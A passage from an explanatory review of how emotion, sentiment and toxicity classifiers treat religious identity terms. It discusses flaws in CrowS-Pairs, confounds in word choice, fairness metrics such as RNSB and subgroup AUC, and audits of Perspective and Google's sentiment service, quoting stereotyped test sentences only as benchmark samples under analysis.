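| Irrelevant or harmless stereotype | 12 | An eighth grader or a first grader enjoys a pirate ship |
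| Names a group that usually goes unnamed | 11 | "The straight / gay man drew his gun" |
| One version is illogical | 10 | "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money" |
| Groups of different kinds | 8 | "an Italian / a spoiled brat" |
| No power imbalance between the groups | 8 | A Scottish or an American horse |
| A name stands in for a group | 7 | "Julius / Tom was the first prisoner" |

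Blodgett and colleagues think these counts are, if anything, too low, because the editor could mark only the flaws he noticed. But in Nangia and colleagues' own earlier follow-up check, crowdworkers had accepted 80 of 100 random pairs. Those workers judged mainly whether one sentence was more stereotyped than the other, while in the audit any flaw on a long list disqualified a pair.

The pair about the Scottish and the American horse is useless for measuring stereotypes, but it can still work in an emotion test because someone who bets on either horse should feel the same. Illogical or unnatural sentences are a bigger problem because a classifier may react to the oddity instead of the group. Kadan and colleagues corrected pairs that changed more than the group, but they describe no check for odd sentences. Their published race examples still include the claim that a woman's money must come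 from drugs because she is white.

The audit gives no separate figures for religion, and a random sample of 100 pairs would include only about seven religion pairs, so it cannot show whether these are better or worse than the others. Blodgett and colleagues also did what they call a non-exhaustive search for mismatched groups beyond the sample. They found that workers had replaced "Jew" with "white" 12 times and "Mexicans" with "Christians" once. Such pairs compare a religion with a race or a nationality.

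After the audit, the creators warned on the *CrowS-Pairs* project page that the collection "may not be a good indicator of the presence of social biases" in language models. Researchers still use it. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as one of two test sets but cautions that a good result does not prove a model unbiased. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of test sets, praises the matched design but notes that short, isolated sentences miss biases that depend on context.

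### Labels, names and pronouns

English grammar often forces a writer to choose between "he" and "she", so the pronoun gives little hint of why someone wrote the sentence. A religious label is optional, and people who write "the Muslim man" instead of "the man" usually have a reason, often that they are writing about religion, conflict or prejudice. The label therefore carries information about the topic as well as the person, and a classifier can learn both.

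A sentence can indicate race with a name or a label. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used only first names, which suggest a racial group without making it the topic. CrowS-Pairs mixes names with labels such as "African Americans". The name "Jamal" occurs 17 times because Nangia and colleagues used it as an example in their instructions to the workers. Comparing "Muslim" with "Jamal" and "she" is therefore partly a comparison of a label, a name and a pronoun. Using labels for all three categories would make the comparison fairer, as in "the Muslim doctor", "the Black doctor" and "the female doctor".

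Labels also sound more natural for some groups than for others. Writers seldom mention that someone is white or straight, because readers assume it, and Blodgett and colleagues attribute some of the awkward sentences in their sample to this habit. The same is probably true of "Christian" in American text. Sentences that do call a person Christian may therefore be about unusual topics, such as churches or politics, which would make them a poor baseline for ordinary life.

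Newer tests try to separate these effects. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in recent large language models, includes a template in which a man or woman walks into a place such as a convenience store carrying an object such as a backpack, and the model has to continue the story. Only the identity word changes, between "Muslim", "Christian", "Jewish", "Hindu" and "secular". The template contains no names, so a reaction to "Muslim" cannot come from a name such as Ahmed. But the design does not separate the label from the topic, since hardly anyone would begin a story with "A secular man walks into a convenience store".

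### "Christian", "Jewish" and "Jew"

The most obvious double meaning is in one of the sentence pairs that Kadan and colleagues print as evidence of bias. Their classifier labelled "Christian saw certain signs from God in the stars" as joy and the version with "Muslim" as fear. Without "a" or "the" before it, "Christian" reads as a man's first name. "Muslim" can't be read that way, so the second sentence is ungrammatical. The label could have changed because of the religion, the missing article or the loss of an ordinary first name.

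A capital letter would not distinguish the name "Christian" from the religious term here, since the word opens the sentence. The BERT version in the experiment also converts all text to lower case, so only context can separate the two meanings. Adding an article to both versions ("A Christian saw", "A Muslim saw") would remove the problem.

Names used to signal race can also have double meanings. In another published pair, the label changed from joy to sadness when a well-spoken young man was called Raven, also the name of a black bird common in gloomy stories, instead of Jake. Pronouns almost never have this problem, which gives gender tests that use them an advantage over tests of race and religion.

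"Jewish" raises a different problem, because a person can be Jewish by descent without being religious. The sample word lists in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) show this difference. The list for Christians has "catholic", "orthodox" and "churchgoer", while the list for Jews has "ashkenazi", "sephardic" and "mizrahi", which refer to Jewish communities with different regional origins. Replacing "Christian" with "Jewish" can therefore change a person's ethnicity as well as their religion. The workers who wrote "white" as the counterpart of "Jew" evidently had ethnicity in mind.

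Race labels sometimes overlap with a second category too. Blodgett and colleagues criticise a pair that contrasts "the Latino man" with "the American man", as if a Latino could not be American. "He" and "she" do not have this overlap.

Swapping religious words can also change a sentence's tone. "Christian" and "Muslim" are each both noun and adjective, but English has separate words for "Jew" and "Jewish". "A Jewish person" is neutral almost everywhere. "A Jew" can be equally neutral, and many Jews use it of themselves, but its long history as an insult makes it sound harsher in some sentences, and using it directly before another noun, as in "Jew lawyer", is offensive. A test that compares "Jew" with "Christian" may therefore measure a reaction to this tone. The racial terms "blacks" and "Black people" differ in a similar way. Researchers could run every sentence with both forms to see whether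 changing the form affects the scores as much as changing the religion.

### Swaps that make a sentence false or odd

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Replacing only the first word produces "Jews go to church", which is false as a general statement. Replacing both nouns keeps the sentence true, but the two sentences then differ in two places, and either difference could change the classifier's output.

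*GRADIEND* (2025) creates training text by taking Wikipedia sentences that contain a word such as "church" and replacing only that word with "synagogue" or "mosque". A sentence about a church and its Lutheran pastor would then describe a mosque with a Lutheran pastor. Gender swaps can also require several changes, such as "he" and "his" to "she" and "her", but there are only a few such words and grammar determines them.

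Kardkovács and colleagues instructed a language model to replace every reference to one religious group with the other group's counterpart and leave everything else unchanged. This produces more natural sentences, but it leaves the choice of a Muslim counterpart for a pastor or Christmas to the model, and a poor choice can change the sentence's emotion.

#### Asymmetric counterfactuals

A swap can also produce a true, grammatical sentence that deserves a different label. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They studied toxicity classifiers, which score how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Their fairness condition is that

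$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\varepsilon$$

for every comment $x$ and every permitted version $x'$ with a different identity term, where $f$ is the classifier's score and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. Asymmetric pairs do not belong among the permitted versions. Their example is "That's so gay", a common insult, against "That's so straight", which is not one. Treating the two alike would mean overlooking the insult.

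They trained a classifier to treat such pairs alike, using most of a set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments and penalising any difference between its scores for a comment and the swapped version. With a strong penalty, the average gap fell from 0.140 to 0.002 on harmless comments and from 0.241 to 0.004 on toxic ones, while overall accuracy hardly changed. But the new classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the ordinary one had caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. It caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed, none of them asymmetric. Narrowing the gap therefore made the classifier somewhat worse at recognising attacks on particular groups.

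Garg and colleagues handle this by focusing on harmless comments, where they expect few asymmetric pairs. They warn that sentiment classification has no equally clear dividing line. Emotion classification has the same problem, since a label such as joy or fear doesn't indicate whether a swap is fair. Their reasoning also casts doubt on the source of the religion sentences, because stereotypes are their main example of asymmetry and about 85% of CrowS-Pairs consists of sentences that express one. Calling Jews greedy repeats an old antisemitic accusation, while the same words about Christians are merely rude. A classifier that gives the sentence about Jews a higher anger score may have detected that accusation.

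Race and gender pairs have this fault too. In one published race pair, a man loves fried chicken because he is white or because he is black. The classifier labelled the white version, which is baffling, as joy and the black version, which is a racist cliché, as sadness. In a gender pair, "Men know how to drive" was labelled joy and "Women know how to drive" was labelled fear. Unlike the sentence about men, the one about women suggests an argument, because it contradicts a familiar stereotype.

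### When belief affects what a person feels

A person's religion can also affect what they feel. An observant Muslim or Jewish guest who discovers pork in the soup may well be upset, while most Christian guests would not mind. A classifier that predicts more sadness or anger for the Muslim and Jewish guests has learned something true about religious practice. Whether a difference reflects bias or religious practice is also a question when researchers ask chat models to answer as believers.

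Swapping gender alone seldom changes the right answer, although "She walked home alone at night" may suggest more fear than "He walked home alone at night". Swapping race can also change it. Nangia and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences in which a man on horseback, named DeShawn in one and Hunter in the other, sees members of the Ku Klux Klan. They note that a Black rider has more reason for alarm, and they doubt that a model should ignore this. They found few such cases in their collection.

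However, belief cannot explain every label change in the religion test. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" in "Tasha fell in love with the Christian man's looks" changed the label from joy to fear. Tasha's emotion is explicit in the sentence, and no religious rule bears on whether she finds the man attractive. This pair is much better evidence of bias than the pair about signs in the stars.

### Whose fear the label records

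The clearest pattern in the experiment, the extra fear labels for Muslim sentences, could mean at least three things. A text may describe fear that Muslims feel ("Muslims here are afraid to walk to the mosque"). It may express fear of Muslims ("I'm scared of the Muslims next door"). Or it may report hostility toward them without stating who is afraid ("Someone set fire to a mosque last night"). A classifier can reasonably label all three as fear, but only the second suggests that the writer is prejudiced.

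According to Kiritchenko and Mohammad, annotators labelled the SemEval-2018 training tweets by judging the mental state of the person tweeting. For example, a tweet complaining about an "idiot" who dented a new car has an anger score of 0.83. The score measures the writer's anger at that person. A fear label therefore means that the writer is afraid, but that writer could be a Muslim after an attack on a mosque or a neighbour who dislikes Muslims.

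The test sentences follow a different convention. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the correct label for "Latisha feels sad" is sadness, which is Latisha's emotion and not necessarily the writer's. A classifier trained on writers' emotions therefore has to identify characters' emotions. CrowS-Pairs has no emotion labels, so its religion sentences follow neither convention.

Kadan and colleagues interpret fear in sentences about Muslims as other people's fear, but fear in sentences about European Americans as the group's own. Neither the training labels nor the test sentences support this distinction. Someone could sort the few dozen training tweets that contain both a Muslim term and a fear word by hand, according to who is afraid of whom.

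Annotators can also label the reader's emotion. For *EmoBank* (2022), they rated the same English sentences twice, once for the writer's emotion and once for the reader's. They agreed more about the reader's emotion and rated it as stronger. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) labels emotions in news headlines, along with the roles of the people involved, and adds the perspective of the text itself to those of the writer and reader. A headline about an attack on a mosque might frighten many readers even though the journalist wrote it calmly. If annotators label readers' reactions, news about violence will link the word "Muslim" to fear whether Muslims are the attackers or the victims.

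More detailed labels would remove much of the ambiguity. *Emotion Recognition under Consideration of the Emotion Component Process Model* (2021) uses REMAN, a collection of fiction in which annotators marked who feels an emotion, what causes it and whom it concerns. With such labels, a model could distinguish a frightened Muslim from a person who fears Muslims.

### Why a bare label should still make no difference

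A sentence like "Some people are Muslim" avoids all of these objections. It is true, contains no stereotype, and remains true and natural if "Christian" or "Jewish" replaces "Muslim". Garg and colleagues report toxicity scores for all three versions.

| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | All identity words replaced by one placeholder | Strong penalty for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
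| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The ordinary classifier scored the Muslim sentence more than ten times as high as the Christian one, and no difference in meaning can justify this. The high score could come from hateful comments about Muslims in the training data or from comments in which Muslims object to hatred. The cause matters mainly to whoever has to fix the classifier, and makes no difference to someone whose harmless comment a moderator removes.

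The table also shows that a simple remedy, the placeholder method, widened the gap between Jewish and Christian sentences. The method makes all words on a list look the same to the classifier, but "Christian" was not on the list used in training, so the gap grew. The penalty method made the three scores almost equal, even though "Christian" was not among its identity terms in training either.

These are toxicity scores, but a similar test for emotions is easy to write. "A Muslim woman bought bread" and "A Christian woman bought bread" express no emotion, so a classifier should choose the same label for both. Sentences with a clear emotion, such as "The Muslim woman was delighted with her present", would also show whether the religious word causes the classifier to choose the wrong label. Neither test works cleanly with crowd-written stereotypes.

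A second reply to the objections is that gender and race pairs share many of the faults. The crowd-written sentences for all three categories come from CrowS-Pairs, so bad grammar or odd logic alone would not necessarily produce a larger gap for religion. But the faults may not be equally common in each category. The audit by Blodgett and colleagues found no flaws in 58% of the tests in Winogender, 38% and 22% in the two parts of WinoBias, and 3% in CrowS-Pairs. Winogender and WinoBias test gender with pronouns and occupations, so their higher rates suggest that sound gender pairs are easier to write. However, researchers wrote those two sets and crowdworkers wrote CrowS-Pairs, which could also explain the difference.

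### How much the wording alone can change

Even a sound sentence pair tests only one wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote seven emotion-word templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus as 40 variants with the same content. For example, "The situation makes her feel sad" became "She is feeling sad due to the situation". A small group of language technology experts reviewed the variants. The researchers then tested a RoBERTa sentiment classifier for gender bias separately on each template.

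Thirteen of the 40 variants gave a different result from the original. In nine, a significant tendency toward higher scores for men disappeared, in three it appeared, and in one it reversed. Some of these changes may be minor, since a small shift in scores can move a p-value across 0.05, but the reversal is less easily explained this way.

Other tasks showed larger effects. Seshadri and colleagues had a pretrained model fill gaps in sentences of the form "[person] is [trait]" and measured the share of negative traits it linked more strongly to men than to women. The share was 21% with "is", 71% with "was" and 3% with "can be described as". A researcher could therefore report opposite gender biases in the same model by changing the verb. In toxicity detection, where the test covered many identity groups, rewording raised one measure of bias by 127% and lowered another by 25%.

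*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings for more models and more kinds of changes to the test sentences. Neither study gives separate results for religion. The fill-in result is also an extreme case, because it started from a single template. A collection of 104 crowd-written sentences averages over many wordings, so one unlucky phrase has less effect on the total, though it can still distort the individual pairs that researchers pick out as examples.

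Newer tests vary the wording on purpose. *MIRAGE* draws details such as the place and the object from fixed lists. Kardkovács and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each test sentence with new vocabulary and grammar, and found biases that the original sentences had not revealed. Because 78% to 93% of the first sentences the model wrote were positive, they also had it write negative versions using antonyms or negation.

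The same method would work for the religion pairs. If "Muslim" changed the label from joy to fear in nine out of ten paraphrases of the sentence about Tasha, the word would be the likely cause. If it did so in only one or two, the published result would mostly reflect the original sentence's phrasing.

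## Sentiment and toxicity scores in word vectors, real comments and a commercial service

Researchers who use matched sentences to study emotion classifiers usually test a classifier they trained themselves, and crowd-written matched sentences have no correct labels to check its predictions against. Tests of sentiment and toxicity avoid some of these problems. Researchers have measured how closely word vectors and language models associate religious words with unpleasant ones, and how often toxicity classifiers wrongly flag real comments about a religion. Journalists have tried out a commercial sentiment tool.

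None of these tests measures emotions, which are distinct from toxicity. For example, "My brother died in the attack on the mosque" is sad and negative but not toxic, and "I love watching them suffer" is toxic even though it expresses joy.

### Negative sentiment in word vectors

In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Sweeney and Najafian tested word vectors without sentences. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors of words from an established list of positive and negative words, then used it to predict how likely each religious term was to be negative. Since the names of religions are neutral, the predictions should be equal.

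If $f(k_i)$ is the predicted probability for term $k_i$ and there are $t$ terms, each term's share of the total is

$$p_i=\frac{f(k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}f(k_j)}$$

Relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between these shares and equal shares of $1/t$:

$$\text{RNSB}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1/t}$$

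The RNSB is zero if all shares are equal, and grows as negative sentiment concentrates on fewer terms. For example, if three religions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the RNSB is 0.087. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 give the same result, because the RNSB depends only on the ratios between the terms' probabilities, not on how negative the classifier rates them.

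Sweeney and Najafian compared three widely used sets of vectors.

| Terms | GloVe | Word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.369 | 0.103 | 0.029 |
| National origin | 0.623 | 0.195 | 0.010 |

If half of the religious terms shared one probability of negative sentiment and the other half shared a lower one, the GloVe result would mean a ratio of about 9 to 1 between the two probabilities, assuming natural logarithms. The ratio would be 2.6 to 1 for Word2vec and 1.6 to 1 for ConceptNet.

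The word list and the type of classifier were the same each time, so the differences come from the vectors. Word2vec was trained on Google News, while ConceptNet combines vectors of this kind with curated sources. The choice of vectors alone can change the religious bias of a sentiment classifier more than tenfold on this measure. The emotion experiment by Kadan and colleagues could not isolate a source of bias in this way.

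Religion has a lower RNSB than national origin in two sets of vectors and a higher one in the third. The comparison is rough because the maximum RNSB, $\ln t$, depends on the number of terms, $t$. Sweeney and Najafian did not test gender or race, and they give no separate results for Christian, Muslim or Jewish terms. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) reports negative associations in popular word vectors with Islamic faith and with having no religion, but also with working-class people, the elderly and conservative politics.

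Word vectors of this type also have only one entry per word, so the vector for "Christian" mixes the religion with the first name.

A tutorial published with the 2017 ConceptNet blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* shows how bias in word vectors affects the scores of whole sentences. It builds a classifier from GloVe vectors and a list of sentiment words, then scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words. The classifier correctly classified 95% of the held-out test words. But it scored "Let's go get Italian food" at 2.04 and the same sentence with "Mexican" at 0.39. Adding 800 neutral words to the training list made little difference, which suggests the lack of a neutral category was not the main problem.

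### Why religion does not lead in the valence study

In language models, a word's vector changes with the words around it. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) used this to measure valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something is. They built phrases that describe a person with twelve adjectives, such as one that starts with "a young thin" and ends with "female person", and checked how each adjective changed the vector for "person".

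They trained a linear classifier to separate 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "rainbow", from 25 unpleasant ones, such as "murder" and "prison". This gave them a direction in each model's vector space that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. The valence score $S$ of a phrase is the position of "person" along that direction. With two options for each adjective, there were $2^{12}=4{,}096$ phrases. The effect size for a pair such as "christian" and "muslim" is

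$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{A}\,S-\text{mean}_{B}\,S}{\text{standard deviation}_{A\cup B}\,S}$$

where $A$ contains the 2,048 phrases with "christian" and $B$ the same phrases with "muslim". A positive value means that the Christian phrases are more pleasant. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues found the strongest average bias for gender identity (0.60), social class (0.48) and sexual orientation (0.42). The next table shows the average size of the effect across the five models, ignoring direction, for seven of the twelve categories.

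| Category | Words compared | Mean size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | cisgender, transgender | 0.60 |
| Age | young, old | 0.50 |
| Social class | affluent, destitute | 0.49 |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual, homosexual | 0.42 |
| Sex | male, female | 0.28 |
| Religion | christian, muslim | 0.24 |
| Race | white, black | 0.20 |

The valence study contradicts Kadan and colleagues less than it first appears to. Most of their gender tests compared men with women, and on that comparison the valence study found about as much bias as it did for religion. The category at the top of the table compares "cisgender" with "transgender", which Kadan and colleagues did not test. The social class result is also hard to compare with the others, because "destitute" describes a misfortune and should sound unpleasant.

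The direction of the religious bias also varies between models. The effect was 0.27 in ALBERT, −0.15 in GPT-Neo, −0.63 in RoBERTa, 0.01 in T5 and −0.16 in XLNet. The three models with negative values rated the Muslim phrases as more pleasant. The positive and negative values partly cancel out in an ordinary average, which is −0.13.

The largest of these results, for RoBERTa, is also the least reliable. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues compared their method's scores with human pleasantness ratings of 399 words. In the final layer, which they used to measure bias, the correlation was 0.48 for RoBERTa and between 0.73 and 0.83 for the other models.

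A second test on GPT-Neo used five adjectives per phrase, in every possible order. Of the most pleasant tenth of these phrases, 65% contained "Christian" and 35% "Muslim". The most unpleasant tenth contained the two words about equally often. GPT-Neo had slightly favoured the Muslim phrases in the first test, so the result depends on the number and order of the other adjectives.

The choice of words may also affect the results, because "Christian" is about 14 times as common as "Muslim" in English books and models may represent rarer words less well. The study includes no Jewish, Hindu or atheist phrases, so it cannot show whether other religions differ more than these two.

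Valence scores may also miss the main pattern in the emotion experiment, where Muslim sentences received more fear labels and fewer sadness labels. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a shift from one to the other might hardly change a valence score. This could explain why T5 shows no valence gap between Christians and Muslims here, even though a larger version of T5 gave Muslim sentences more fear labels. Alternatively, the fear labels may come from the fine-tuning tweets, which the models in the valence study were not trained on.

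Researchers have since applied similar methods to newer models. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compares people with three language models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku) by the valence of the words they associate with different groups. Both people and models showed significant differences between religions, but people were less biased than the models about religion and at least as biased about ethnicity. Comparing models with people shows whether a model reproduces common attitudes or exaggerates them. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) extends the 2023 method by measuring how much valence varies across phrases, because a text can be strongly positive or negative without being biased.

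### Toxicity classifiers and real comments

In toxicity research, people label each comment as toxic or harmless, so researchers can count errors instead of differences in output.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to the training data, where some identity terms appeared far more often in toxic comments than in comments overall.

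| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 |
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |

By this count, "muslim" was more strongly linked to toxicity than "black" or "white", but much less strongly than "gay". The published list does not include "christian" or "jewish". If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as a held-out sample, about 9.6%, then roughly 19% of training comments with "muslim" were toxic, compared with 58% of those with "gay". The word "muslim" appeared in only about 130 training comments, of which perhaps 25 were toxic, so the classifier had few examples of its use to learn from.

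To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They tested the result with 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

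The average AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while it hardly changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages lowered the template AUC to 0.946, so the gain did not come just from having more text. Dixon and colleagues trained each version ten times, which makes a chance result less likely. The gain is direct evidence that the training examples caused part of the bias. But their classifier was not a pretrained language model, and Steed and colleagues later found that such changes to the training data had little effect on pretrained models.

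#### Measuring errors for each group

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, moved from templates to real comments. They released 1.8 million comments from online forums, now usually called Civil Comments. People rated the toxicity of every comment and marked which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Seven of the group options were for religion, including Christian, Jewish, Muslim and atheist. Human raters can recognise a reference to a group, such as "people who do not believe in any god", even when the comment contains no identity term.

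Borkan and colleagues split the comments by group and by toxicity, then compared the scores of the resulting sets. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to eight comments:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions Muslims | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Does not mention Muslims | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.85 |

The *subgroup AUC* uses only the comments that mention Muslims. Both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1.

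The *background positive, subgroup negative* (BPSN) AUC compares harmless comments that mention Muslims with toxic comments that do not. One harmless comment scores 0.70, higher than a toxic one at 0.60, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. A low BPSN AUC suggests false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, a moderator would remove all four toxic comments, but also one of the two harmless comments that mention Muslims. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would keep that comment but miss the toxic one at 0.60.

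The *background negative, subgroup positive* (BNSP) AUC compares toxic comments that mention Muslims with harmless comments that do not. A low value is a sign of missed attacks, but here the value is 1, the highest possible.

These measures do not change when a classifier raises one group's scores only slightly, because the order of toxic and harmless comments stays the same. For this reason, Borkan and colleagues also defined an average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is

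$$\frac{1}{2}-P(\text{background score}>\text{subgroup score})$$

In the example, both harmless comments about Muslims score higher than both harmless background comments, so the probability is 0 and the gap is 0.5, the largest possible. A gap of 0 would mean that neither group tends to score higher.

#### The results by group

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. Both tended to score harmless comments about identity groups too high. This was strongest for groups that people often attack online, including Black people, gay people and Jews, and weakest for men, Christians and Asian people.

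The level of bias varies among religions and among races. Jews and Christians are near opposite ends of the scale, as are Black people and Asian people. Asking whether religion or race has more bias hides these differences. In the emotion experiment, however, the clearest results involved Muslims.

The real comments also showed more bias than the templates. None of the 20 identity terms with the worst results on the templates was religious, although the full list included "muslim". The lowest BPSN AUCs in the older version of Perspective were 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian", compared with 0.99 for "black" and 1.0 for "white", "male" and "female". A classifier may handle a template such as "I am a Muslim" correctly but still show bias when people discuss religion at length. However, real comments also differ in topic and length, so they cannot isolate the effect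 of one word as a matched pair can.

According to the ConceptNet blog post, Perspective gave "Christianity is a major world religion" a toxicity score of 37%, and the same sentence with "Islam" 66%. A 2018 update to the post adds that Perspective's public demo had begun to display low scores as "not toxic" without a fundamental change to the model. Users of the demo could mistake the new label for a reduction in bias.

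### When a higher average score is correct

Comments about one religion may really be hostile more often than comments about another. Researchers call a label's true frequency in a group its base rate. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 15% of those mentioning men, 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning gay people. Borkan and colleagues publish these figures for gender and sexual orientation, but not for religion or race.

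Suppose that 200 of 1,000 comments about Muslims are toxic, and 100 of 1,000 about Christians. A classifier that correctly scores every toxic comment 1 and every harmless one 0 will still give the comments about Muslims twice the average score, 0.20 compared with 0.10.

The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, counts errors among harmless comments only:

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{harmless comments flagged as toxic}}{\text{all harmless comments}}$$

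The perfect classifier flags no harmless comments about either group. Suppose a worse classifier flags 40 of the 800 harmless comments about Muslims (5%) and 9 of the 900 about Christians (1%). The extra flags on comments about Muslims are still errors, even though a larger share of the comments about Muslims is toxic.

A classifier that uses accurate base rates can still produce unequal false-alarm rates. If, for example, 60% of ambiguously worded comments about Muslims were toxic but only 40% of those about Christians were, a classifier that flags anything more likely than not to be toxic would flag all the ambiguous comments about Muslims and none of those about Christians. This would minimise the total number of errors, but the only harmless comments flagged would be about Muslims. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that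 a website might remove them, or might review them first and publish them sooner.

The same reasoning applies to emotions. If tweets about Muslims express fear more often than tweets about Christians, their average fear score should be higher. Bias shows up as fear labels on tweets that express some other emotion.

#### Raters can be biased too

Error counts are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. Borkan and colleagues say that raters' biases may affect a toxicity classifier, and they tried to reduce this problem by having many people rate each comment.

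Suppose the raters in the example above labeled 20 hostile comments about Muslims as harmless, along with the 800 that really are. If the classifier correctly flags all 20, the measured false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7.3%, because these correct decisions count as errors. Raters who find any criticism of Islam toxic would instead raise the apparent base rate, and a classifier that learned from them could pass the test while removing legitimate criticism. Publishing results separately for raters of different religions would help show how much the labels depend on who gave them.

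#### A recent test for Muslim identity

In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Toxicity Classification for Muslim Identity Contexts* (2026), Hasan used the Civil Comments data to examine false alarms on comments related to Muslims. A baseline classifier had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on these comments, a tenfold disparity. Giving training examples different weights reduced the rate to 0.15%.

In absolute terms, the rate fell from about 27 to 1.5 wrongly flagged comments per 1,000 harmless ones. A large relative gap can thus involve a small share of comments, though on a busy platform it may still affect many people. A lower false-alarm rate alone does not show that a classifier has improved, since one that never flagged comments about Muslims would have a rate of zero. The share of missed attacks also matters, as it did for the correction that Garg and colleagues tested.

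### The 2017 test of Google's sentiment tool

Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (October 2017) reported on Google's Cloud Natural Language, a commercial service that companies use to rate text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The service rated "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Sikh" as more positive and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative.

Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) repeated part of the test and gave numbers for several sentences.

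| Sentence | Score reported by Mashable | Score after the Motherboard story |
|---|---|---|
| I'm a jew | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| I'm black | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| I'm a homosexual | −0.5 | not given |
| I'm queer | −0.1 | not given |
| I'm straight | 0.1 | not given |

The Jewish sentence scored the same as "I'm black" and much closer to neutral than "I'm a homosexual". A difference of 0.1 may also mean little, because the scores are reported to only one decimal place. The clearest finding is that the scores differ at all, since each sentence merely states an identity and none should be rated more negative than the others.

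The religious sentences are not well matched. "I'm Christian" uses an adjective, while "I'm a Jew" uses a noun, which may sound harsher. "I'm Jewish" would have been a fairer comparison. The noun cannot be the whole explanation, though, since "I'm a Sikh" also uses one and scored higher than "I'm Christian". Neither article gives a score for a Muslim sentence.

A Google spokesperson apologised and promised to "correct this specific case" and improve the models, according to Matsakis's follow-up for Motherboard, *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased*. The changed scores in Mashable's report suggest that the service was already changing within days, but the score for the Jewish sentence got worse.

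Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* do not mention a correction for identity terms. They list an August 2023 preview of a second version of the service, whose sentiment analysis uses a model based on PaLM, one of Google's large language models. The old scores may not apply to this version, and no one appears to have published a retest of the 2017 sentences on it. A useful retest would also need new sentences, because neutral scores on the old ones could mean that Google fixed those famous examples without removing the wider bias.

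Later audits of commercial services have focused on moderation. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) reports that every service it tested over-flagged text about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, and that most did not reliably detect hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Google's service performed worst overall and tended to flag too much, while Microsoft's often missed hate speech.

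*Lost in Moderation* (2025) extends this kind of audit to five services, including Google's Natural Language tool and OpenAI's moderation service. It also describes an earlier evaluation in which Perspective sometimes flagged too much text about specific groups but showed no systematic bias against any particular target. The test by Kardkovács and colleagues is more direct recent evidence on whether sentiment scores differ by religion.

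## How chat models attribute emotions to believers

Chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 can classify emotions if a user asks which emotion a text expresses. Researchers studying religious bias have mostly given them other tasks, such as continuing a sentence about Muslims or answering as a believer. Changing the religion in the prompt often alters the output, but the direction and size of the change vary widely between models. One study measured the effects of religion, race and nationality in the same way, and the effect of religion was not consistently larger than the other two.

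### Three tasks that measure different things

| Task | Example | What a gap between religions can show |
|---|---|---|
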